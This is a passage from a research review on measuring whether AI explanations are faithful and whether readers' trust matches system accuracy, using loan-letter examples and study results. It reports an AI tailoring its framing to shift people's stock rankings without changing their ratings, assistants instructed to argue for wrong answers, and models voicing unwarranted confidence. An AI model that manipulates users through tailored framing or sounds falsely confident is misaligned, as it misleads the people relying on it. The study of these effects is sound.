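A model scores correctness by estimating whether the explanation supports, contradicts or is neutral towards the statement that it "identifies cues that support assessing message risk". Detector evidence raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.592, which is still modest because a completely neutral explanation would score 0.5. The statement doesn't specify whose cues count, so an explanation could satisfy it with cues that the detector never used. An and colleagues describe the two personas' scores as comparable, although the calmer persona scored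 lower than the neutral persona and its explanations were about two school grades easier to read.

Two professionals with experience in online safety and education then compared explanations written for the two personas. They found the highlighted cues realistic and the differences in style reasonable, and they suggested grouping related cues. They also warned that words about deliveries or urgency appear in legitimate messages. They assessed whether the explanations were plausible, not whether they were faithful to the detector.

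VEXA's main metrics are automatic, so they do not measure what ordinary readers perceive. Its evaluation also included only scams that the detector had classified correctly, and the results therefore do not show how the two styles would present a false alarm, where a convincing explanation could do the most harm.

### Why coverage and support are both needed

VEXA's formula measures coverage, the share of decisive factors that an explanation reports. It needs a companion measure, support, which is the share of the explanation's own reasons that the evidence backs:

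support = supported reasons ÷ all reasons given

Suppose a language model restyles the loan letter and the new version gives five reasons: the debt ratio, the missed payments, the seven months in the job, low savings and recent applications to other lenders. The bank's model used only the first three. Coverage is 3/3, a perfect score on VEXA's formula, but support is 3/5.

| Letter | Coverage | Support |
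|---|---|---|
| All three true reasons | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| All three true reasons and two invented ones | 3/3 | 3/5 |
| The debt ratio only | 1/3 | 1/1 |
| All three factors, but with the short time in the job described as a strength | 3/3 if a mention is enough, otherwise 2/3 | 2/3 |

Coverage and support should be measured together, because a letter that mentioned every line of the applicant's file would score 3/3 on coverage, and a letter that said very little could score well on support. The five-reason letter might also mislead an applicant into building up savings, which the model doesn't use, while the letter that gives only the debt ratio doesn't warn them about the missed payments.

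An invented reason can still be a true statement. If the applicant's savings are low, a sentence citing them as a reason would pass a check against the file and fail only a check against the model's decisive factors. The auditor should say which check produced each figure. Here, support would be 4/5 against the file and 3/5 against the model.

Coverage can also account for how much each factor mattered. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system that explains clinical predictions, reports a "SHAP-mass coverage" of 0.942, based on the influence of the factors mentioned and not just their number. If the debt ratio accounted for 60% of the loan model's total influence, the missed payments for 30% and the job for 10%, a letter that omitted the job would have a coverage of 2/3 by count and 90% by weight. The weighted figure summarizes the decision more fairly, but the simple count is better at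 showing when a letter leaves out a minor factor that someone would rather not mention, such as a postcode.

### Asking readers how grounded an explanation seems

The simplest measure is a rating scale. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) asked 9 experts and 11 lay people to judge replies to questions about an AI system's loan decisions and diabetes risk assessments. For each of 20 questions, participants saw one reply built from a fixed template and one written by a language model. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the information was "accurate and grounded in the given context and data".

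| Raters | Template replies | Model-written replies | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.54 | 3.82 | below 0.01 |
| Lay people | 3.59 | 3.79 | 0.42 |

The paper reports that lay raters judged the model-written replies more factually accurate than the templates, while experts judged them less accurate. The experts' preference for the templates is clear, but the lay difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups gave the model-written replies almost the same score, but experts rated the templates nearly a full point higher than lay people did. Lay raters may have marked the templates down for their wording, which the researchers admit was sometimes technical and unpolished.

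The language model sometimes made serious mistakes when explaining SHAP charts, misreading which direction the bars pointed. Experts gave those replies 2.35, against 4.55 for the templates. Lay raters also seemed to notice a problem and scored them lower (3.29 against 3.91, p = 0.09), but they still preferred the model-written replies overall.

These figures warrant caution. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was only 0.02 for factual correctness among experts and 0.04 among lay people, even though the researchers calculated it from the three most consistent raters in each group. A technical fault also hid some charts from participants. Because the replies differed in content as well as style, the study cannot isolate the effect of wording.

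Ratings also reflect factors unrelated to evidence. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated the logical accuracy of fallacious comments 0.82 points higher when the source was labeled as human than when it was labeled as AI. Ratings of general quality are even less suited to measuring groundedness. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that factual errors influenced people's overall scores for AI responses much less than refusals to answer did.

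Readers cannot easily rate what is missing, either. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) passed texts through a chain of 100 AI rewrites, each relaying the important parts to the next. A 195-word news article shrank to about 50 words and kept on average 8.8 of its 26 facts, quotations and other details. Hedges were among the first things lost. Across the experiments, readers found the relayed texts more credible than the originals but recalled fewer facts. In the loan audit's terms, perceived groundedness rose even though coverage fell sharply.

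### Error-spotting and source checking

In an error-spotting task, readers look for mistakes, so researchers can compare their judgement with a known answer and find problems that ratings miss. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, compared how 216 people and 14 language models rated film recommendations. Some of the explanations came from a model that had no access to the viewer's history or the recommender's workings, so it could only guess at the real reason for a recommendation. The researchers concluded that neither people nor models reliably detect non-factual explanations and that developers should audit them separately. However, they never asked raters directly whether an explanation was true, and doing so might have improved detection.

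Hosking and colleagues instructed five language models to answer assertively, cautiously or in no particular manner, and asked crowdworkers directly to mark factual errors, using Wikipedia or Google if necessary. The researchers then checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Manner | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
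| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | about 5 points |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | about 16 points |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | about 22 points |

Crowdworkers marked errors in assertive responses about a tenth as often as the researchers did, but in cautious responses more than half as often. The language models tested are now old, but the result is about people and remains a standard warning against treating human ratings as proof of accuracy.

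In this task, a reader who reports no error may have checked every claim or none. Readers' general impressions also affect their answers. Hosking and colleagues included some responses to the wrong question as an attention check, and crowdworkers marked these as less factual, although answering the wrong question does not make a statement false. Asking people to look for errors probably also makes them more suspicious than an applicant reading a letter at home, so the task may overstate how many errors ordinary readers notice.

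Source checking measures whether readers open the payslip, case file or web page behind a claim, and researchers have used it to compare personas. It shows what people do without prompting them to find fault. But a reader who opens nothing may be convinced, busy or indifferent, and may treat the presence of a citation as a sign of credibility. Opening a document also does not show what the reader concluded from it. A bank could learn more by planting a discrepancy, such as a credit record that shows only one missed payment when the explanation claims more, and recording whether officers open the record and whether they report the mismatch.

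### The gap between perceived and actual groundedness

Comparing the audit with readers' judgements requires a common unit. One way is to show readers the whole explanation, then list its reasons and ask which ones the evidence supports. The gap is then a subtraction:

gap = share of reasons that readers judge supported − share that the audit finds supported

A positive gap means that readers give the explanation too much credit, and a negative one means they give it too little.

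A change of style can widen the gap between the error rates reported by crowdworkers and researchers by changing either rate, and the figures from Hosking and colleagues combine both effects. Compared with no instruction, the assertive manner widened the gap by about 6 percentage points. About 2 of those points arose because crowdworkers marked fewer errors, and about 4 because the researchers found more. The 4-point increase is uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 responses in each manner, so it amounts to two or three responses. The cautious responses also differed in content, as they tended to be shorter and to contain fewer statements that could be wrong.

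Later experiments have controlled the content more tightly, though none discussed here repeats the original design. The closest is the study by Park and colleagues, in which readers of confident explanations reported fewer errors. This supports the idea that confident wording alone can hide mistakes. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied confidence and detail separately and asked 304 people how strongly they believed a statement before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs most, so a more assertive text is not always more influential. But the study measured belief in the statement, and a reader can believe a statement without thinking the response supported it well.

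The wording of the loan letter with five reasons can widen the gap even when its claims stay the same. The audit gives the letter a support score of 60% whatever its style. If readers accept an average of 3.5 of the five reasons (70%) in a neutral version and 4.5 (90%) in an authoritative version, the gap grows from 10 to 30 points entirely because of the wording.

Now suppose the letter gives only the three true reasons, so its support is 100%, and readers again accept 70% of the reasons in the neutral version and 90% in the authoritative one. The authoritative wording raises acceptance by the same 20 points as before, but this time it narrows the gap between acceptance and support from −30 to −10 points. A bank that tested the wording only on well-grounded letters would conclude that it improves readers' judgement.

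An average gap can also hide individual mistakes. If a reader of the five-reason letter accepts both invented reasons but only one of the three true ones, they have accepted three out of five, the same share that the audit supports. The gap is zero even though the reader misjudged four of the five reasons. Reporting acceptance separately for true reasons (1/3) and invented ones (2/2) reveals these errors.

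## Measuring whether trust matches the system's accuracy

A decision can be wrong even when every reason in its explanation is supported, so anyone testing a style of explanation also needs to know whether readers' trust matches the system's accuracy. A higher trust score is a problem if the system is right half the time, but it may be an improvement if the system is almost never wrong.

The test set needs to include wrong decisions, because if every decision were correct, the explanation style that led readers to accept all of them would score best.

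### Two wordings and 100 decisions

Suppose a system makes 100 decisions, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. Readers who see plainly worded explanations accept 68 of the right decisions and 8 of the wrong ones. Readers who see the same reasons in warm wording accept 76 and 16. Four measures describe the difference:

overreliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

underreliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

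calibration gap = share of all outputs accepted − share of all outputs that are right

discrimination = share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

| Measure | Plain wording | Warm wording |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 8/20 = 40% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Underreliance | 12/80 = 15% | 4/80 = 5% |
| Calibration gap | 76% − 80% = −4 points | 92% − 80% = +12 points |
| Discrimination | 85% − 40% = 45 points | 95% − 80% = 15 points |
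| Appropriate responses | 68 + 12 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

The last row adds the right decisions that readers accepted to the wrong ones they rejected, and the total is 80 for both wordings. Reporting only that total would suggest that warmth made no difference, although it doubled the number of wrong decisions that readers accepted. Readers who accepted all 100 decisions unread would also score 80. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Sixteen measured the accuracy of final decisions, which has this weakness, while 13 measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance.

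The other measures can also mislead when reported alone. Readers who accept 64 right decisions and 16 wrong ones have a calibration gap of zero, because they accept 80% of the outputs of a system that is right 80% of the time. But they accept the same share of right and wrong decisions, so they would do just as well by accepting 80% at random. Readers can also have a good discrimination score despite a large calibration gap. Those who accept 40 right decisions and one wrong one score 45 points, the same as readers of the plain wording, but they reject half of the system's right decisions.

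Discrimination in percentage points also tends to shrink when readers accept nearly everything, because little room remains between the two rates. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used a measure from signal detection theory that separates people's ability to tell right advice from wrong from their general willingness to accept it:

d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

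Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The plain wording gives a d′ of 1.29 and the warm wording 0.80. If warmth had only made readers more willing to accept decisions, d′ would have stayed at 1.29, and readers of the warm wording, who accepted 95% of the right decisions, would have accepted about 13 of the 20 wrong ones. They accepted 16, so in this example warmth also made it harder to tell right decisions from wrong ones.

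The formula can't be used when a reader accepts all or none of the wrong outputs, because z is then infinite. This happens often in tests with few errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a standard correction, which adds one half to the number accepted and one to the total. A reader who accepts none of four wrong outputs then has an acceptance rate of 0.5/5, or 10%.

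Some studies ask readers how confident they are that each output is right, instead of asking them to accept or reject it. The calibration gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. For discrimination, researchers can use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right output gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a reader rates three right outputs at 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones at 70% and 50%. Mean confidence is 70% and accuracy is 60%, so the gap is +10 points. The right output has the higher rating in five of the six right-wrong pairs, so the AUC is 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. An explanation style that added 10 points to every rating would double the gap and leave the AUC unchanged.

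### When one mistake costs more than the other

The two wordings tie at 80 appropriate responses, but this count gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Suppose accepting a wrong decision costs $500, while rejecting a right one costs $50 in unnecessary checking. Mistakes then cost $4,600 with plain wording (8 × $500 + 12 × $50) and $8,200 with warm wording. If the two costs are swapped, the totals are $6,400 with plain wording and $2,800 with warm wording, so the warm wording is the better choice despite its lower discrimination.

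The tie between warm and plain wording also depends on how often the system is right. If it were right in 95 of 100 cases and readers accepted the same shares of correct and incorrect decisions as before, they would respond appropriately to about 91 decisions with warm wording and 84 with plain. If it were right in half the cases, they would respond appropriately to about 58 with warm wording and 73 with plain.

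Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, include the payoffs of decisions in their measurement. They compare people's performance with what a rational decision-maker would expect to achieve on the same task. They then distinguish the loss caused by following the system too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to recognize which cases call for following it. The two losses probably need different remedies. A general warning could reduce excessive acceptance, but readers can only tell cases apart if something in the explanation differs between them, such as wording that varies with the model's confidence.

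### Why ratings and behaviour come apart

People rate their trust in a system as a whole but decide whether to rely on it case by case. They may ignore a system they trust, or have to rely on one they do not trust much, as Raees and Papangelis point out. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *"Are You Really Sure?"* that higher self-reported trust does not necessarily go with better reliance. Researchers have nevertheless mostly used questionnaires. Nearly all the studies listed in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on explainable AI, measured trust by self-report.

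The way an AI frames its arguments can change people's decisions without detectably changing how they rate the AI. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a preassigned ranking, and rank them again. For half of the participants, the AI adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their background and values, but kept its recommendation and evidence the same. With this adaptation, 59.2% of participants reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it, and rankings moved further towards the AI's. The adaptation had no detectable effect on any of seven ratings of the AI, including trust and perceived correctness. Adapting the AI's manner to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on rankings. Because several rankings were defensible, the study shows that the AI influenced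 participants but cannot show that they relied on it too much.

Confidence can also rise without a gain in accuracy. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and showed them first the AI's answer and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence in their own answers, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

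In another of their experiments, 80 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who read a language model's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, against 55.5% with explanations by human experts and 47.0% with the model's probabilities. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between these groups, but with 20 people in each, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, those who read the language model's explanations agreed more often with right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and more often replaced wrong answers with right ones (47.5% against 27.5%). The explanations differed in content, so these results are not evidence about wording, but they do show that people can accept more right answers without correcting fewer wrong ones.

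Behaviour can also be ambiguous, because a reader who accepts a correct output may have recognised its quality or may already have held the same view. To tell these apart, most of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked people to decide first, then showed them the AI's advice and let them change their minds. Researchers can then calculate how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Berger and colleagues used this method on ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong, a difference of only 14 percentage points. In the datasets that included explanations, the explanations had no consistent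 effect on people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

This approach suits professionals who form their own judgement before seeing the system's, but it works less well for people opening a decision letter, who usually haven't worked out an answer beforehand. It also changes what the measures mean. The overreliance formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix counts only right first decisions that people changed to wrong ones and divides them by all initial disagreements, so its results are not comparable with the 40% and 80% in the example.

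### Whether readers correct their trust with experience

Readers who trust a system too much might come to trust it less as its mistakes accumulate. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen.

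In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the assistant always argued against the participant's answer. Participants who received feedback learned the right answer after each conversation. The table shows how many participants adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

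| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

When people received feedback, they relied much less on the unhelpful assistant than on the helpful one, but without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to whether they followed the assistant's fifth answer. Experiment 3 gives the strongest evidence, because the researchers assigned feedback at random and the effect of the assistant's record depended significantly on feedback (p < 0.001). The percentages are lower in Experiment 3 because participants had answered its last question correctly and with great confidence, whereas they were unsure about the last question in the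 first two experiments.

Experiment 3 also included 217 people who received a recommendation with no conversation. They followed it much less often, but feedback produced a similar pattern. With feedback, 25% followed the helpful source and 6% the unhelpful one, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback. Experiment 4 compared AI assistants with human advisers, and only the AI assistants gained significantly from a better record.

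Trust in the AI started high. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, before the AI had any track record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. A perfect record did not raise that figure significantly, while a mixed record was followed by a drop to 55%. Designers may therefore be wrong to expect users to start out sceptical and gradually come to trust a system.

Feedback improved calibration more clearly than discrimination. In Experiment 3, the assistant's last answer was always wrong. Among people whose feedback had shown it to be right four times, 67% switched from their own correct answer to its wrong one, compared with 38% of those without feedback. The people with feedback had reasonably concluded that the assistant was reliable, but this did not help them spot an isolated error.

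A pooled analysis of first and last conversations supports this reading. The AI persuaded 81% of people when it was right and 71% when it was wrong, a difference of 10 points. The estimated difference was about 1 point for people who had been 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for those who had been 90% confident. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people catch errors mainly when they are already confident in their own answer and need the system least.

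Ratings and behaviour diverged in these experiments too. Participants in Experiment 1 rated their likelihood of following the unhelpful assistant's advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just adopted its answer. That was not always a mistake, since the assistant was right in about half of those last conversations. In Experiment 2, people without feedback rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often than the helpful one, but followed both about equally. Both measures were needed to show that these people had noticed a difference but had not adjusted their behaviour.

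The experiments have clear limits. The assistants argued for wrong answers because they were instructed to, participants earned nothing extra for accuracy, and all five conversations took place in one session. The researchers also did not vary wording. Participants were more likely to be persuaded when the assistant's first message flattered them, but the researchers had not assigned flattery at random, so something else may explain the link.

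Many people who work with automated decisions get little feedback on whether those decisions were right. A lender, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A test should therefore give readers only as much feedback as they will get in practice, and its designers should not count on experience to correct excessive trust later.

### Why effects on wrong outputs need so much data

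The average effect of warm wording is how much it raises acceptance overall, and the interaction is how much more it raises acceptance for wrong outputs than for right ones. In the 100-decision example, warm wording adds 10 points for right decisions and 40 for wrong ones, so the interaction is 40 − 10 = 30 points.

Interactions are hard to measure because each of the four groups (plain and right, plain and wrong, warm and right, warm and wrong) contains only part of the data, and the errors in all four averages add up. Gelman (2023) shows in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that with four equal groups, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of the average effect. The sample needed grows with the square of the standard error relative to the effect size, so an interaction as large as the average effect needs four times the data, and one half as large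 needs 16 times. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting the half-sized interaction. Estimates that did reach significance would, on average, overstate that interaction more than threefold.

An interaction is harder to detect when the system is accurate, because there are few errors to study. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, the interaction's standard error is 2.5 times that of the average effect, so detecting an interaction half the size of the average effect takes 25 times as much data. Suppose warmth raises acceptance of right decisions by 8 points and of wrong ones by 16. The average effect is then 9.6 points and the interaction, the difference between the two effects, is 8 points, so detecting the interaction takes about nine times as many judgements. If 500 were enough for the average effect, the interaction would need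 about 4,500. These figures assume that judgements are independent and vary equally in every group.

Many studies are too small to detect an interaction between explanation style and whether the AI is correct. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found a median power of 0.18, meaning an 18% chance of detecting an interaction of typical size. Even a comparison of styles on wrong outputs alone can need more people than researchers recruit. On the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found that people corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors when they read a language model's explanations and 37.5% when they saw its probabilities. But each group had only 20 people, who saw four errors each, and the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.055).

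Researchers can get more from the same number of participants by showing each one both right and wrong outputs. In simulations for the same psychology paper, this raised statistical power by 75%. Making half of the test outputs wrong also helps, and researchers can later weight the results to match the system's real accuracy. But participants who notice so many errors may become more suspicious than they would be of the real system.

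To tell whether warmth affects trust in wrong outputs differently from trust in right ones, researchers need to test the interaction directly. Comparing the two p-values isn't enough, because the effects may be the same size even if one is significant (p = 0.03) and the other is not (p = 0.20). The research blog Data Colada lists this mistake as one reason so many small studies appear to find interactions. When a sample is too small to test the interaction properly, researchers can still report the estimated effect for each kind of output with its margin of error.

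## Choosing how certain the explanation sounds

A writer can help readers separate a system's right decisions from its wrong ones by making an explanation sound less sure when the system is less likely to be right. For the refused loan, the bank has five options:

| Option | What the letter could add | Varies between decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wording throughout | "The figures leave no doubt." | No |
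| Hedges throughout | "We think this was the right decision, but we are not certain." | No |
| Targeted hedges | "This was a close decision", only when the score was near the cut-off | Yes |
| Numerical confidence | "About 72% of decisions with a score like yours are right." | Yes |
| General warning | "Automated decisions can contain mistakes." | No |

Each of these additions is a claim that evidence can support or contradict, unlike a greeting. For example, "The figures leave no doubt" is false if the applicant's score was near the cut-off.

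People tend to treat a plain statement as a confident one, so leaving out phrases about certainty also affects how confident an explanation sounds. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites earlier research showing that people rely on plain answers even more than on answers with phrases such as "I'm certain".

Language models seldom hedge unless told to. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that when prompts asked models to express confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. It also found that the human preference ratings used to train models were biased against uncertain wording, which may partly explain why they seldom hedge. The models it tested are now old, but a developer who lets a model choose how certain to sound should still check its output.

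### What readers infer from a default explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and each model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen option relative to the others. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers asked it whether each answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

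Participants saw each question with the model's explanation, but not the model's confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read default explanations, which the models wrote without any instruction about certainty.

The researchers calculated the AUC and the expected calibration error. For the calibration error, they grouped answers into bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, so a score of zero is perfect. The last column of the table shows the results for wording matched to the model's confidence.

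| Measure | Model | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error | PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error | GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUC | GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUC | PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUC | GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

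Steyvers and colleagues call the differences between the models' and readers' figures the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. With default explanations, readers distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, while the models' confidence distinguished them fairly well. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that was missing from the explanations.

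Readers also tended to think the models were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may have exaggerated this, because the researchers included many that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a large sample of trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment, so a reader who knew the model's usual accuracy would have overestimated its accuracy in the experiment. The selection does not explain the discrimination gap as easily, because the model's confidence and the readers' confidence were measured on the same questions.

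Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In a second set of experiments, 179 people saw long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words) or a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Confidence rose with each increase in length, but the average AUC, which measures how well readers told correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, with moderate evidence that the two did not differ. The longer explanations also had more content, so the effect is not purely one of wording. A bank that adds a paragraph about how lenders use debt ratios could likewise make its officers more confident in a refusal without helping them notice a wrong one.

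### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The second set of experiments also varied how certain the explanations sounded. The models wrote explanations using the phrases "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and readers' confidence rose at each step. The researchers had spread these phrases evenly across the questions, so a model might use "sure" for an answer to which it gave a low probability.

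To estimate the effect of matched wording, Steyvers and colleagues discarded the ratings in which the phrase did not fit the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations when confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" when it was above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" when it was higher. In the remaining ratings, the discrimination gap was smaller than with default explanations, by about two-thirds for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o mini and a third for PaLM2. Calibration improved for all three models, and readers' ratings of GPT-4o mini's answers were better calibrated than the model's own confidence.

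This was a simulation, since nobody used a system whose wording was consistently matched. Readers who met many misleading phrases may have learned to discount them, in which case a consistent system would do better than the simulation suggests. But the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data, which inflates the figures. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, readers of GPT-3.5's explanations had an AUC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203, still better than with default explanations.

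The content of the explanations changed too. When told to explain why it was not sure of a correct physics answer, GPT-3.5 gave a confused reason and then named a different answer as correct. In a follow-up with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, which came closer to changing only the wording. The results were similar, with AUCs of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM2.

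Matched wording helped participants judge the model better, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A hedge is more useful when the reader has another way to check the decision. A loan officer can open the file, and an applicant can ask for a review if the letter explains how.

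### Hedges that ignore correctness

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, an influential early experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. For two of these groups, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

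| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25).

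The hedges helped even though they were random. The AI was no better than a coin toss and people did well without it, so anything that made them rely on it less was likely to improve their answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. But they were about equally accurate on both (75.7% and 73.6%), which suggests that the hedges made them more careful in general rather than helping them spot particular errors.

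The benefit would probably disappear with a more accurate system. If the AI were right 95% of the time, hedges that sent people to do their own research, which is around 74% accurate, would do more harm than good. Microsoft now includes first-person hedges in its design guidance as a possible way to reduce overreliance, but it warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's users.

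### Hedges that target errors

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when hedges do point to errors. They used recordings of a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks it from 24 similar ones and places it on a board the person can't see. The 210 participants took the person's role and read the conversation up to one of GPT-4.1's messages. They then chose to accept the placement, have it changed, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction.

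The placements were the same for everyone, and only about 36% were right. One group read the AI's original messages, which were often vague. Three other groups also read a precise description of the piece the AI had placed, and two of those groups saw hedges on some turns. For one, the researchers used the correct solution to add hedges to about half of the wrong turns and none of the right ones. For the other, hedges appeared when the AI's uncertainty was high. A fifth group read the original messages but could see the board.

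| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| Message and description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| Message, description and hedges on wrong turns only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
| Message, description and hedges based on the AI's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |
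| Original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong placements at the same rate. The description alone reduced acceptance of wrong placements by about 21 points without making the AI sound less confident. It changed the content of the messages rather than their wording, giving people something to compare with their instruction.

To isolate the effect of the hedges, the researchers compared the same turns with and without them. Acceptance fell from 59% to 34% on the 36 wrong turns that received a perfectly targeted hedge. Acceptance of right turns, which had no hedges, went from 79% to 74%, not a significant change. Acceptance of the wrong turns without a hedge also fell, from 51% to 37%, so the hedges may have made people somewhat warier in general.

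The hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty used the same wording but appeared on 29 wrong turns and 13 right ones. On the wrong turns, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%, but the drop was not significant (p = 0.22). On the right turns, it fell from 87% to 49%. People accepted errors without a hedge slightly more often than before (62% against 56%), perhaps because the missing hedge reassured them, though a difference this small may be chance. This group distinguished right placements from wrong ones no better than people who saw descriptions without hedges, and possibly worse.

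The hedges were only slightly better targeted than random ones would have been. Of the 42 hedges, 29 (69%) were on wrong placements, but about 64% of all placements were wrong. On the turns in the study, the AI's uncertainty had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

The perfectly targeted hedges are not an option for a real product, because a developer who knew which answers were wrong could correct them. They show the most that hedging might achieve. The participants also judged recordings of a system that was usually wrong, and might respond differently to hedges from a reliable one.

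### Why a hedge is only as useful as its signal

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the signal, meaning the score that determines which decisions get a hedge. Suppose a bank's model makes 80 right decisions and 20 wrong ones, and officers who see no hedges accept 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that a hedge lowers acceptance by 30 points wherever it appears. Then:

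change in discrimination = 30 points × (share of wrong decisions hedged − share of right decisions hedged)

| Decisions hedged | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Calibration gap | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 16 | +12 points | 15 points |
| All 100 | 52 | 10 | −18 points | 15 points |
| 20 right and 5 wrong (random) | 70 | 14.5 | +4.5 points | 15 points |
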